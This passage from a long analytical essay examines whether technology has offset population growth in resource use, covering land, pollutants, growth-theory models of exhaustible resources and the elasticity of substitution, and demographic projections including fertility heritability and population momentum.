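Growing the harvest of 2020 with the yields of 1970 would have required about 24 million square kilometres more cropland, nearly the area of North America. This is the usual argument for "land sparing", the idea that higher yields save forests and grassland from being ploughed. The calculation assumes that people would have produced and eaten just as much food with 1970 yields, but food would have been much more expensive, people would have eaten less, especially less meat, and some would have died.

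James Stevenson and colleagues (2013) used an economic model that let prices and diets adjust to estimate how much more cropland the world would have had in 2004 without the improved varieties that international research had bred for poor countries. They estimated 18 to 27 million hectares, or at most 0.27 million square kilometres. This figure covers only new varieties from one research effort, while the larger figure from the simple calculation covers all gains in yield everywhere. Even so, the gap is so wide that the simple calculation must overstate the land saved several times over.

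Higher yields of staple foods shrink the area planted worldwide, because people do not eat much more rice when it becomes cheaper. But higher yields can increase farmland locally, for the same reason that greater efficiency can increase total resource use. A district growing soybeans or palm oil for export can sell far more without affecting the world price, so a better variety makes farming more profitable, and farmers clear more forest to grow it.

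Thomas Rudel and colleagues (2009) looked for land sparing in national statistics from 1970 to 2005. Yields and cultivated area most often rose together. Where the area fell, the country usually imported grain or paid farmers to take land out of use. These results don't refute the land-sparing argument, which concerns the world's total cropland, including the fields that grow imported grain. But they do mean that a government can't rely on better seeds to protect a particular forest.

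Regional changes in land use fit this account. The International Resource Panel counts land under crops, pasture, planted forest and cities as intensively used. Between 1970 and 2020, high-income countries reduced this area by 1.2 million square kilometres. Latin America increased its area by 38 per cent, adding 1.2 million square kilometres of pasture and 0.7 million of cropland, and Africa's total grew by 2.1 million square kilometres. The panel links much of this expansion to international demand for soy, palm oil, beef and timber, and to weak enforcement of land laws. In Africa, where yields are low and population has grown fastest, population growth is probably the more direct cause.

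Land-clearing seems to be slowing but has not stopped. According to Carbon Brief, emissions from changes in land use averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year from 2016 to 2025, about 21 per cent less than in the previous decade. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new forests absorb about half as much carbon as permanent deforestation releases. New forests are also usually poor habitat for the species that lived in the old ones.

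Higher yields also required more of other resources. Farms withdrew about 2.3 trillion cubic metres of fresh water in 2000 and 2.9 trillion in 2020, a rise of about a quarter, which closely matches population growth. Over the same period, factories and power stations reduced their water use by about a fifth, and the world's total withdrawal rose by about 14 per cent. Fertiliser takes natural gas to make and pollutes rivers when it washes off the fields. Technology kept the area of farmland nearly level partly by using more water and energy, which moved some of the pressure from land to other resources.

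### Sulphur and ozone

Sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and smelting metals, damages lungs and causes acid rain. In the United States, emissions have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1970, while the economy has grown about fourfold and the population by about 60 per cent. Some of the recent fall came from power companies switching from coal to gas. But by 2007, before most of that switch, emissions had already fallen by more than half, even though Americans were burning more than twice as much coal as in 1970.

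American power companies cut their sulphur emissions by buying coal with less sulphur and by fitting scrubbers, which spray chimney gases with a chemical that captures the sulphur. Neither step saves a company money, so hardly any would have taken it voluntarily. The Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed limits, and a 1990 law capped total emissions from power stations and let companies trade permits. China later made its power stations fit scrubbers, and its emissions fell by more than half while its coal use stayed near record levels.

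Imports cannot explain these results, because world emissions of sulphur dioxide have also roughly halved since their peak around 1980, while population has nearly doubled. The technology already existed and regulation made companies use it, as Commoner would have expected.

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is an even clearer success. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, spray cans and foam before chemists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Countries have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

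People still have refrigerators, and far more of them, because manufacturers found other chemicals that worked at modest cost. Once each refrigerator uses almost none of the old chemicals, the number of people who own one hardly affects total use. The replacements had a drawback that Ehrlich and Holdren would have recognised. Many of them are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

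Both successes had features that most resources lack. A few companies made the harmful chemicals or owned the chimneys, so governments could enforce the rules. The harm came from an impurity or an ingredient that nobody wanted for its own sake. Consumers paid a little more and noticed little difference. Carbon dioxide is harder to cut because it is the main product of burning fuel, although solar and wind power may come to replace fossil fuels as the new refrigerants replaced the old ones. Land has no comparable substitute, and the houses and bridges people want contain a lot of material.

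### The verdict by resource

| Resource | Period | World total multiplied by | Use per person multiplied by | What held it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | about 1950–2025 | 6 | 1.8 | Efficiency, partly |
| Materials | 1970–2024 | 3.4 | 1.6 | Efficiency, weakly |
| Greenhouse gases | 1970–2020 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Efficiency and cleaner fuels |
| Fresh water | 2000–2020 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Savings in industry |
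| Intensively used land | 1970–2022 | 1.1 | 0.5 | Higher yields |
| Sulphur dioxide | about 1980 to now | about 0.5 | about 0.3 | Regulation |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | late 1980s to now | about 0.01 | almost 0 | Regulation and substitutes |

For energy and materials, technology has not substituted for population control, and total use would have risen even with a constant population because use per person rose too. For greenhouse gases, water and land, emissions or use per person held steady or fell, so population growth accounts for all of the increase in the totals. Slower population growth would probably have helped most with these. Technology fully substituted for population control only for the two pollutants at the bottom, and it needed laws to do so.

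Total resource use can be too high even when it has stopped rising. Technology has its best long-term record with land, yet the International Resource Panel attributes more than 90 per cent of global biodiversity loss and water stress to growing and harvesting biomass. A modest rise in the world's water use can also coincide with severe local shortages. The panel cites an estimate that 201 river basins, home to 2.7 billion people, face severe water scarcity in at least one month of the year.

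The conclusion about carbon dioxide is the most likely to change soon. If emissions fell for five years in a row while oil supplies were normal and the world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year, and they also fell in India and other countries still building their infrastructure, technology would be reducing emissions faster than growth in population and income was raising them. A fall in 2026 alone would be very weak evidence of this.

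The important evidence on materials will come from China, where the IEA reports that cement and steel production contracted noticeably in 2025. If China's material footprint per person now levels off well below that of rich countries, and India and Africa later build their cities with less material than China did, the long rise in world extraction since 1970 will look like a construction boom that was bound to end. If India and Africa instead follow China's path, extraction will keep rising for decades, even if population growth stops.

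Researchers could settle the argument over American metals by estimating the steel, copper and aluminium in every category of imported and exported goods for each year since 2000, then adding net imports to the official figures. For farmland, satellite maps that separate staple foods from export crops could show whether forests near the most productive new farms are shrinking faster than forests elsewhere.

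## Whether growth theory lets technology outrun finite resources

World extraction of materials has risen for more than fifty years, but that does not prove the rise was inevitable. In the early 1970s, economists asked whether an economy that depends on a finite stock of resources could, in principle, sustain everyone's consumption forever. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report based on computer simulations, had warned that continued growth could end in collapse. According to *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019), a history of the dispute that followed, Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read the report and decided to work out what economic theory implied.

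*The Review of Economic Studies* published Solow's answer in a 1974 special issue, along with papers by Joseph Stiglitz and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. Stiglitz (1974) allowed for population growth in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, so his result is the most relevant to whether technology can substitute for population control.

### Stiglitz's condition

Stiglitz assumed that the economy's output follows the formula

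Q = e^(λt) × K^α × R^β × L^γ, with α + β + γ = 1.

- Q is output in year t.
- K is capital, such as machines and buildings.
- R is the amount of an exhaustible resource, such as oil or copper, that the economy uses in the year.
- L is labour, which grows at the same rate n as the population.
- λ is the rate of technical progress, the yearly rise in output from the same inputs.
- α, β and γ give the percentage by which output rises when capital, the resource or labour rises by 1 per cent.

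Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function. In competitive markets, α, β and γ are also the shares of output that go to the owners of capital, the owners of the resource and workers, respectively.

As in the IPAT identity, the growth rates of the factors add up. Suppose that resource use falls at a rate ρ every year, and that output and capital both grow at a rate g, as they do when an economy invests a steady share of its output. Then

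g = λ + αg − βρ + γn.

Consumption per person stays constant if output grows exactly as fast as population, so that g = n. Putting n in place of g and using 1 − α − γ = β gives

λ = β(n + ρ).

Use of a finite stock has to fall, but the rate at which it falls, ρ, can be as close to zero as one likes. An economy can therefore sustain consumption per person if the rate of technical progress, λ, is greater than the resource's share of output, β, times the rate of population growth, n. Stiglitz states this condition as λ/n > β.

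If the resource share is 5 per cent and population grows 1 per cent a year, technical progress needs to only slightly exceed 0.05 per cent a year. Rich countries have usually achieved many times that rate.

The figure of 0.05 per cent is a limiting case in which resource use falls extremely slowly. The economy must then start by using almost none of its stock, or the stock will run out. If use falls by 1 per cent a year, which is fast enough to make a stock worth a hundred years of present use last indefinitely, the requirement doubles to 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.1 per cent.

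Rising consumption requires much faster technological progress. If consumption per person grows at a rate a, the required rate of progress becomes λ = β(n + ρ) + (1 − α)a. The table uses a capital share α of 30 per cent.

| Goal | Technical progress needed each year, population growing 1% | Technical progress needed each year, population constant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant consumption per person, resource use falling 1% a year | 0.10% | 0.05% |
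| Constant consumption per person, resource use falling 2% a year | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Consumption per person growing 2% a year, resource use falling 2% a year | 1.55% | 1.50% |

In the last row, stopping population growth removes 0.05 of the 1.55 points. If Stiglitz's formula describes the world, running out of minerals and fuels is a very weak reason for population control.

This can be reconciled with the earlier arithmetic, in which the same goal required resource use per unit of output to fall by 4.9 per cent a year, and each point of population growth offset about one point of that decline. Resource use per unit of output still falls by 4.9 per cent a year in Stiglitz's model, but capital and general progress bring about most of the fall. In the formula, a 0.05 per cent gain in the productivity of the whole economy does as much good as a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency with which it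 uses the resource. Better accounting software, for example, can therefore make up for a shortage of copper.

### Output from almost nothing

Solow used the same kind of formula but left out technical progress and population growth, so capital alone had to make up for the shrinking resource. He found that consumption can stay constant forever if capital's share of output is larger than the resource's share.

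Suppose the economy adds the same amount of capital every year. As the capital stock K grows, output can stay constant while resource use R falls in proportion to K^(−α/β), where α and β are the shares of output going to capital and the resource. If those shares are 30 and 5 per cent, the exponent is −6, so doubling the capital stock cuts the resource needed to one sixty-fourth. Yearly resource use then shrinks fast enough to add up to a finite total. If α were smaller than β, it would shrink too slowly, and any finite stock would run out.

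Both results assume, as Solow himself said, that output per unit of resource has no upper limit. He reasoned that if the economy could produce without the resource, there would be no problem to study. If output per unit of resource had a ceiling, a finite stock could yield only finite output, and no level of consumption above zero could last forever. He was interested in the case where production needs the resource but output per unit of it has no ceiling, and he chose his formula to fit that case. Couix objects that this puts the mathematics before any account of how production works. The objection is fair, because Solow identified what must be true for consumption to last but did not show that it is true.

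Even with this assumption, capital alone cannot keep up with a population that grows at a steady rate forever, because Stiglitz's condition fails for any positive n when λ is zero. Solow considered steady population growth unrealistic over the time it takes to exhaust a resource, so his optimistic result assumes that population growth ends somehow.

A society might also fail to choose a path that is open to it. Dasgupta and Heal modelled a society that gives less weight to the welfare of later generations. Without technical progress, its preferred plan eventually lets consumption fall towards zero, even where a constant level was possible. Stiglitz worked out one such plan for a growing population, which *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), a conference volume, reproduces. Each year the society should use up a fraction of its remaining stock equal to the discount rate minus the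 rate of population growth. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, that is 3 per cent of the stock if population grows by 1 per cent a year and 4 per cent if it is constant. In either case consumption per person holds up only if technical progress is at least 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per cent a year, which is four times the bare minimum but still modest.

### When the resource is hard to replace

The favourable result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the resource becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital, firms cut their use of it relative to capital by σ per cent. The Cobb–Douglas formula fixes σ at 1. If σ is above 1, the economy can produce output without the resource.

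If σ is below 1, output per unit of resource has a ceiling. With σ = 0.5 and a present resource share of 5 per cent, the formula becomes

1/Q = 0.95/K + 0.05/R,

where K now stands for capital and labour together, and all three quantities are multiples of today's level. However large K becomes, 0.95/K can only shrink to zero, so Q can never exceed 20R. A stock worth fifty years of present use could then supply at most a thousand years of present output. If output grew by 3 per cent a year it would last about 115 years, and if a constant population held growth to 2 per cent, about 155 years. These are upper limits, since approaching them would take an unlimited amount of capital.

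Progress that makes only workers and machines more productive does not raise this ceiling. To keep consumption per person constant, the efficiency of resource use must rise at a rate of at least n + ρ. If population grows by 1 per cent a year (n) and resource use falls by 2 per cent (ρ), the required rate is 3 per cent a year, compared with 0.15 per cent in the Cobb–Douglas case. Each extra percentage point of population growth requires a full extra point of growth in resource efficiency.

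For exhaustible resources, the dispute over population control depends largely on whether the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs is above or below 1. Stiglitz pointed out in 1979 that what matters is its value when resource use has become very small, not its current value. Firms may find it easy to save the first half of their copper and nearly impossible to save the last tenth. Substitution could also be hard now and become easy later, if scarcity pushes firms into a completely different technology.

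### The objection from physics

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist at Vanderbilt University, thought this argument about elasticities missed the point. He had argued since 1971 that economists should base their theories on thermodynamics, the physics of energy. In his comments on Stiglitz in the 1979 volume, he called the formula a "conjuring trick".

One of his objections was that capital is itself made of resources, so accumulating it without limit would exhaust them. This objection fails against the models as they stand. In Solow's and Stiglitz's models, new capital comes out of yearly output, which already uses the resource, and the finite stock is still enough because output per unit of resource rises fast enough.

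His better objection was that the inputs play different roles. Workers and machines transform materials, but they cannot create the material they work on. More capital can reduce waste, and a better design may provide the same service with less matter or energy, but he held that these savings must also have a limit. His former student Herman Daly illustrated the point in a 2006 talk, *The steady-state economy and peak oil*, by mocking the idea of baking a fifty-pound cake from five pounds of ingredients by stirring hard and using a big enough oven.

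Georgescu-Roegen also argued that technology could keep improving for ever without passing a certain point, since a rising sequence can have an upper limit. His model was the heat engine. An engine that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most about 66 per cent of that heat into work, however good its design. But he applied this limit to fuel extraction, which does not convert heat into work. Couix notes that he never said clearly which physical law limits the whole economy.

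In 1997, three years after Georgescu-Roegen's death, the journal *Ecological Economics* invited Solow and Stiglitz to answer his critique, which Daly restated with five added questions. Solow agreed that economic activity must conserve mass and that the economy depends on the environment for materials and waste disposal. But he thought the entropy law, by which usable energy degrades into useless heat, was "of no immediate practical importance" for modelling a short period in one small place. Daly replied that the law already matters every day, because nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice.

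Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years. Economists write them as if they ran to infinity, but "no one takes these limits seriously". He added that output means the value of services, not their weight. A drinks can contains far less aluminium than it used to, and a pocket calculator does the work of a heavy machine.

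The reply about value is the stronger one. Conservation of mass means that products cannot weigh more than the materials used to make them, but it does not limit what people will pay for a product of a given weight. Daly claimed that extra workers and machines add nothing to output when materials are fixed, which is true only if output is measured by weight. However, food, heating and transport each require some minimum physical input, and they matter most to the people whose consumption most needs to rise. Drinks cans have already become several times lighter, and another reduction of that size looks impossible.

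If the model holds for only 60 years, it no longer shows that consumption can last for ever. Even 60 years is demanding. In the example with incomes growing by 2 per cent a year, output is about six times as large after 60 years and resource use has fallen to 30 per cent of today's level, so each unit of output uses one-twentieth as much of the resource. If energy intensity kept falling at its pace since 1950, it would only halve in 60 years. Intensity could fall faster under pressure, but the model requires a decline far outside experience.

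Ayres and Miller (1980), in *The Role of Technological Change*, took a position between the two camps. In their model, knowledge replaces scarce resources by making their use more efficient, but efficiency has an upper limit because every machine must contain some of the resource and replacing worn-out machines takes a steady supply.

Solow later moved some way towards his critics. In 2009 he wrote that it was more realistic to think about a switch to a lasting source of energy, such as solar or wind power, than about his 1974 exercise. Such a source gives a steady flow, so its use does not have to decline and ρ is zero. The depletion term then drops out of Stiglitz's condition, but the population growth term remains because more people have to share the same flow.

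### When people produce the inventions

In Stiglitz's model, technical progress comes from outside the model and arrives at the same rate whatever happens to the population. Groth and Schou (2002) describe this as the gap that later work tried to fill. Kremer and Jones held that people produce ideas, and if they are right, population growth affects both sides of the condition.

Jones's assumption that ideas get harder to find implies that, in the long run, technical progress is proportional to population growth. Call the proportion φ, so that λ = φn. Stiglitz's requirement, λ = β(n + ρ), then becomes

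n = βρ/(φ − β).

With β at 5 per cent, φ at 0.25 and resource use falling by 1 per cent a year, population must grow by 0.25 per cent a year to keep consumption per person constant. If population grows faster, consumption per person rises; if it grows more slowly, consumption per person falls because there are too few new researchers to offset the decline in resource use. Changing only the source of technology in the model makes population growth a requirement instead of a burden.

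In *Population Growth and Natural-Resource Scarcity* (2013), Lucas Bretschger modelled an economy in which every sector needs the resource and knowledge drives growth. He found that population growth and poor substitution for the resource are both necessary for a sustainable level of consumption. Labour is the crucial input to research, so a growing workforce keeps invention going. Poor substitution helps because workers can do little in manufacturing without the resource, so some move to research, where they are worth more. Bretschger's *Malthus in the Light of Climate Change* (2020) extends the argument to climate change.

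Population growth helps in these models because research depends on the number of people. The result would weaken if a country could get more inventions by educating a constant population better, or if laboratories needed much of the scarce resource. Population also cannot grow forever, so a model that requires permanent population growth can describe only a limited period. The model's surprising result on poor substitution is more useful, because it shows that a low σ need not stop growth if scarcity shifts effort towards invention.

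### When births respond to scarcity

In another group of models, parents decide how many children to have. Peretto and Valente's *Growth on a finite planet* (2015) finds a state in which population is constant while income per person keeps growing exponentially. Resource scarcity determines the size of that population. An earlier version (2011) also finds that this size does not depend on technology, so inventions make people richer without increasing their number. If the economy moves towards this state by itself, it needs no population control.

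The answer again depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), this time between labour and the resource. If the resource is in fixed supply, each 1 per cent of population growth reduces the amount available per person by about 1 per cent and raises the resource's price relative to wages by about 1/σ per cent.

If σ is 2, the price rises by half a per cent, so each person's income from the resource falls. Parents have fewer children, and population stabilizes. If σ is 0.5, the price rises by 2 per cent, so each person's income from the resource rises. Parents have more children, the resource becomes scarcer, and population grows explosively. A population that starts too small shrinks in the same self-reinforcing way. Population growth can therefore be disastrous when substitution is hard, the reverse of what Bretschger found, but it does little harm when substitution is easy.

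The model's weak point is its assumption that richer parents have more children, since births have usually fallen as incomes rose. If that pattern holds, higher income from a scarce resource would lower births rather than raise them, and difficulty in replacing the resource would steady the population. The model also largely leaves out how the income from the resource is divided. Where a few owners receive most of it, the people having most of the children would face only the higher prices.

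Peretto and Valente's *Sustainable Growth and Secular Trends* (2024) finds that innovation can drive growth in the long run, but that exhaustible resources and population pressure may stop a country's development before then. This leaves a larger role for voluntary family planning in poor countries than their 2015 result suggests.

### Clean technology with a growing population

In *Directed Technical Change, Environmental Sustainability, and Population Growth*, Peter Kruse-Andersen (2019) compares two effects of population on emissions. More people produce more goods and so more emissions, but they also include more researchers, who may find cleaner ways to produce. These researchers reduce emissions only if they work on clean technology, and without a policy to encourage this, many will work on whatever is most profitable.

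A carbon tax or subsidies for clean research can shift researchers toward clean technology. In *The faster the population grows, the higher the carbon tax needed*, an article summarising the published version of the study, Kruse-Andersen concludes that such policies reduce but do not eliminate the environmental burden of population growth. Faster population growth requires a higher tax, and slower growth may be necessary to keep the tax at a level voters accept. In this analysis, population growth is therefore harmful on balance, although governments could in principle offset the harm. That result depends mainly on the assumed direction of research and how high a tax people will tolerate.

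Here population control makes a carbon tax easier to pass, a smaller role than Ehrlich and Holdren wanted for it. In an article on a London School of Economics website, Kruse-Andersen expected about 40 per cent more people by 2100. The United Nations' medium projection now implies a peak only about a quarter above today's population, so the pressure on the tax is smaller than Kruse-Andersen assumed.

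Climate policy also depends on how easily one input can replace another, in this case clean and dirty sources of the same service. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, which sets out an influential model, shows that if clean inputs can replace dirty ones easily enough, a temporary tax or subsidy is sufficient, because researchers keep improving clean technology without help once it is ahead. Delay is costly because dirty technology keeps improving, so clean technology takes longer to catch up. Solar and coal electricity are close to perfect substitutes when the sun shines, so the climate may be an easier case than phosphate or farmland.

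### Measuring the elasticity

Solow and Stiglitz relied on 1972 estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin, which put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and other inputs above 1. Stiglitz also reasoned that if σ were well below 1, the share of national income going to a resource's owners should rise as the resource becomes scarcer. Land's share has instead fallen from as high as 50 per cent to far less, although there are now many more people per hectare.

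The fall in land's share of income shows that land has not become scarcer in the economic sense, but it does not show that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. Yields rose so much that the effective supply of land grew faster than the population, so land's share would have fallen even if σ were 0.5. Stiglitz accepted that either substitution or rising yields could explain the fall. The two explanations have different implications for the future, because the first relies on substitution that is already possible and the second requires yields to keep rising.

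Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, such as those behind the rebound calculations, are mostly below 1. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found that this elasticity is close to zero from one year to the next in the United States, but that energy-saving progress sped up sharply after the oil price shocks of the 1970s. Firms could do little to save energy with the machines they had, but they got better ones over the following years. The evidence therefore supports the pessimists over a single year but may support the optimists over thirty.

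All these figures come from a period when energy and minerals were plentiful. Georgescu-Roegen compared the economist to a doctor who observes one man until the age of thirty and concludes that he will never have hardened arteries. Stiglitz had already argued that pessimists must show that substitution is hard, that tastes will not adapt and that the prospects for resource-saving inventions are poor. Georgescu-Roegen answered that optimists had never proved the opposite. Neither has good grounds for putting the burden of proof on the other, and Stiglitz suspected that the data would not settle the dispute.

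Better evidence would come from a resource whose use falls for decades because of a firm limit while the economy around it keeps growing. Examples would be a river basin that caps groundwater pumping or a group of countries that tightens a carbon cap every year. If users spend a roughly constant share of their income on the resource as its supply shrinks, the long-run elasticity is about 1 and Stiglitz's condition is a fair guide. If the share is still rising after firms have had twenty or thirty years to replace their equipment, output per unit of resource is approaching a ceiling. Researchers would also have to measure technical efficiency directly, to distinguish substitution from invention, and count the resources used to make imports.

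## Whether population growth stops by itself, and what limiting it achieves

Growth theory usually assumes that population grows at a steady rate forever. If births fall far enough without any policy, growth stops, and technology has to make up for only a limited number of extra people. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, with an 80 per cent chance of a peak this century. Women now have 2.3 children on average, one fewer than in 1990, and fertility is below replacement in more than half of all countries.

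Population growth from today's 8.3 billion to 10.3 billion over 60 years averages about 0.36 per cent a year. In the earlier example, where income per person grows by 2 per cent a year, intensity would have to fall by 2.3 per cent a year to keep total resource use flat, against 2.0 per cent with a constant population. Over the 60 years, income growth multiplies output by 3.3 and population growth multiplies it by 1.24. On this projection, stopping population growth immediately would only slightly reduce the improvement needed from technology for resources whose use rises with income, though it would matter more for farmland.

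### How firm the projections are

Other forecasters expect quite different numbers.

| Projection | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| IIASA, central scenario, 2026 | about 10.2 billion, around 2080 | about 10 billion |
| *The Lancet*, 2020 | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| Earth4All | about 9 billion, mid-century | lower than at the peak |

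In the *Lancet* projection, schooling and contraception bring fertility down further than in the United Nations projection. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the *Lancet* projection put 183 of 195 countries below replacement by 2100. Earth4All, a group that models sustainable development, assumes large investments in education, health and economic development in its lowest population projections. The Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic institute that works with IIASA, also assumes that education strongly affects births. It has had to raise its projections twice in recent years, according to Population Connection (2024).

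Estimates of the chance that world population will peak this century have also varied widely. *Dimensions of global population projections* cites a 2001 forecast that put it at 80 to 90 per cent. The United Nations put it at about 30 per cent a decade ago and has since raised it to 80 per cent. Each percentage reflects the spread of results from a single method, not the chance that the method is wrong. Recent revisions have mostly lowered the projected population, and the United Nations now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did ten years earlier. In October 2026 the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship projection.

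Some population researchers think the United Nations projections are too low instead. They argue that the projections rest on decades in which governments and donors paid generously for family planning, and that this support has since weakened. If they are right, the end of growth that seems to come "by itself" in the projections is partly a result of past policy, and the world's population will pass 10 billion sooner and by more than the United Nations expects.

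Forecasters have no good reason to expect population to stay at its peak. In IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the demographer Samir KC extends four scenarios to 2300. In the central one, women have 1.75 children each in the long run, and population falls to about 4.2 billion. That is close to the 4 billion that Keegan and colleagues want by 2200, though it happens a century later and without a population target. KC's scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people, so the long-run forecast depends mostly on average family size after the peak. According to *Long-term population projections*, annual births probably peaked in 2014.

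### Why births fall

Nearly all these forecasts assume that every country completes the demographic transition. In a typical farming society without modern medicine, there are about 40 births a year for every thousand people and nearly as many deaths, so the population hardly changes. Clean water, vaccines and better food then cut deaths to perhaps 15 per thousand, while parents go on having as many children as before. The population grows by 2.5 per cent a year and doubles in 28 years. Some decades later birth rates fall too, and growth slows or stops. Birth rates have now begun to fall in every country.

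Researchers agree on this pattern much more than on its causes. Better child survival explains part of it. If a third of children die young, a couple who want three grown children need four or five births, but they need only three once nearly all children survive. Better survival does not explain why so many couples now want only one or two children.

Kremer's economic explanation, that children cost more as parents grow richer, fits the low birth rates of rich countries, but often not the timing of the decline. French couples began having smaller families around 1800, when most of them were peasants. The English followed only in the 1870s, although England was richer and had more industry. Within Europe, births often fell at about the same time among people who shared a language or religion, even where their incomes differed. This suggests that people also picked up the idea of small families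 from neighbours, teachers and, later, television.

Contraception lets couples who want fewer children act on that wish, and schooling gives women other ambitions and more say in the decision. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* adds biological and environmental causes and calls for research that combines all these causes. It also notes that recent projections assume fertility will settle at about 1.66 to 1.75 births per woman. Nothing in the theory of the demographic transition explains why fertility would stop at that level, and South Korea's has already fallen to about 0.7.

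If prosperity lowers births, keeping poor countries poor to save resources would keep their populations growing. If births fall mainly because of contraception and girls' schooling, governments can bring forward the peak in population without waiting for incomes to rise.

### Whether large families restore growth

People from large families tend to have somewhat larger families themselves. If they inherit the tendency, each generation contains more of them, and births should eventually rise again. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this into the United Nations' own forecasting method. For countries that have completed the transition, they replaced the assumed long-term average with an equation from animal breeding:

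Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and Δf is its change over five years. The heritability h² is the share of the differences in family size that genes account for. A generation lasts g five-year steps, and g is set at six. θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in.

θ is always larger than f unless all families are the same size. Suppose five women have one child each and five have three. The average woman has two children. But 15 of the 20 children come from families of three, so the average child grows up in a family of 2.5. Collins and Page assume a standard statistical spread of family sizes (a Poisson distribution), for which θ is exactly f + 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3/6 = 0.05 births every five years. A country with 1.6 births per woman returns to replacement in about 50 years.

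This model projected 12.4 billion people in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion under the United Nations' assumptions at the time. Projected European fertility was 2.46 births per woman instead of 1.83, and the chance that world population would stabilise this century was below 5 per cent.

The speed of the recovery depends almost entirely on the heritability of fertility, which is hard to measure. Collins and Page used 0.3, the middle of a range of 0.2 to 0.4 based largely on studies of twins and families. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, which would double the wait to 100 years. Direct comparisons of parents and children show an even weaker effect. In *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, each additional sibling is associated with about 4 per cent more children, or 0.07 of a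 child at 1.8 births per woman. If fertility rose by 0.07 a generation instead of 0.3, the return from 1.6 to 2.1 births per woman would take about seven generations, or about 200 years.

Researchers also disagree about whether the link between parents' and children's family sizes is getting stronger. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, describe it as substantial and growing. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France it was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for those born in the 1960s.

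Even a strong link between parents' and children's family sizes does not guarantee growth, because some children of large families choose small ones. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have three children each, or 1.5 daughters, and 60 per cent of the daughters stay in the group. Each woman is then replaced by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 women, so the group shrinks by a tenth every generation. Unless outsiders join, it grows only if more than two-thirds (1 ÷ 1.5) of the daughters stay. Parents' and children's family sizes would still be correlated in this population, so a correlation alone cannot show that growth will return.

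Women in the high-fertility group must also keep having more than two children each. Surveys cover 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries with almost 45 per cent of the world's people. In 46 of them, women are having fewer children by the age of 30 than earlier generations did. In the United States, women who attend religious services have more children than those who don't, but family size has fallen by about a fifth in both groups.

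Kolk and colleagues offer another reason why low fertility could last. Their model, described in Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), separates the family size people are inclined to want from the way of life they adopt. At the start, 80 per cent of people are inclined towards small families but have no example to copy. Once an example appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. The remaining people, who prefer large families whatever others do, then slowly become the majority. But if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing, births stay low.

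Collins and Page accept most of this. They assumed that no new cultural change would push fertility down, and warned that such changes could delay the recovery. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, writing as one of the paper's authors, called it a fair question whether fertility will ever rise back above replacement. Their equation predicts that fertility will rise by about 0.1 in a decade, but since their starting point fertility has fallen to 1.6 in the United States and 1.4 in Europe. Ten years is a short test, though, and yearly fertility drops temporarily when women postpone births.

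The Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America, are the best evidence that selection for large families could eventually reverse population decline. They number about 400,000, have large families, keep most of their children in the community and double roughly every twenty years. At that pace they would need over 200 years to reach a billion. Selection of this kind therefore gives little reason to doubt that world population will peak this century, but more reason to doubt that it will keep shrinking for many centuries afterwards.

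### Why a smaller population takes so long

Population keeps growing for decades after births fall, because past growth has left many young people who have yet to become parents. Demographers call this momentum. In a simple model of a country, everyone lives to 75 and has children at about 25. Every couple has had four children, so each generation is twice as large as the one before. The country has 4 million people under 25, 2 million between 25 and 50, and 1 million older than that. From today, every couple has two children in one scenario and one child in the other.

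| Years from now | Two children per couple: young + middle + old | Total, millions | One child per couple: young + middle + old | Total, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 |
| 25 | 4 + 4 + 2 | 10 | 2 + 4 + 2 | 8 |
| 50 | 4 + 4 + 4 | 12 | 1 + 2 + 4 | 7 |
| 75 | 4 + 4 + 4 | 12 | 0.5 + 1 + 2 | 3.5 |

With two children per couple, the population still grows by 71 per cent. With one child per couple, it rises at first, takes 50 years to return to its starting size, and then halves every 25 years.

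The world is much further through the demographic transition than this country, but the effect is still large. The United Nations attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the growth it expects by 2054, to today's young age structure. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s.

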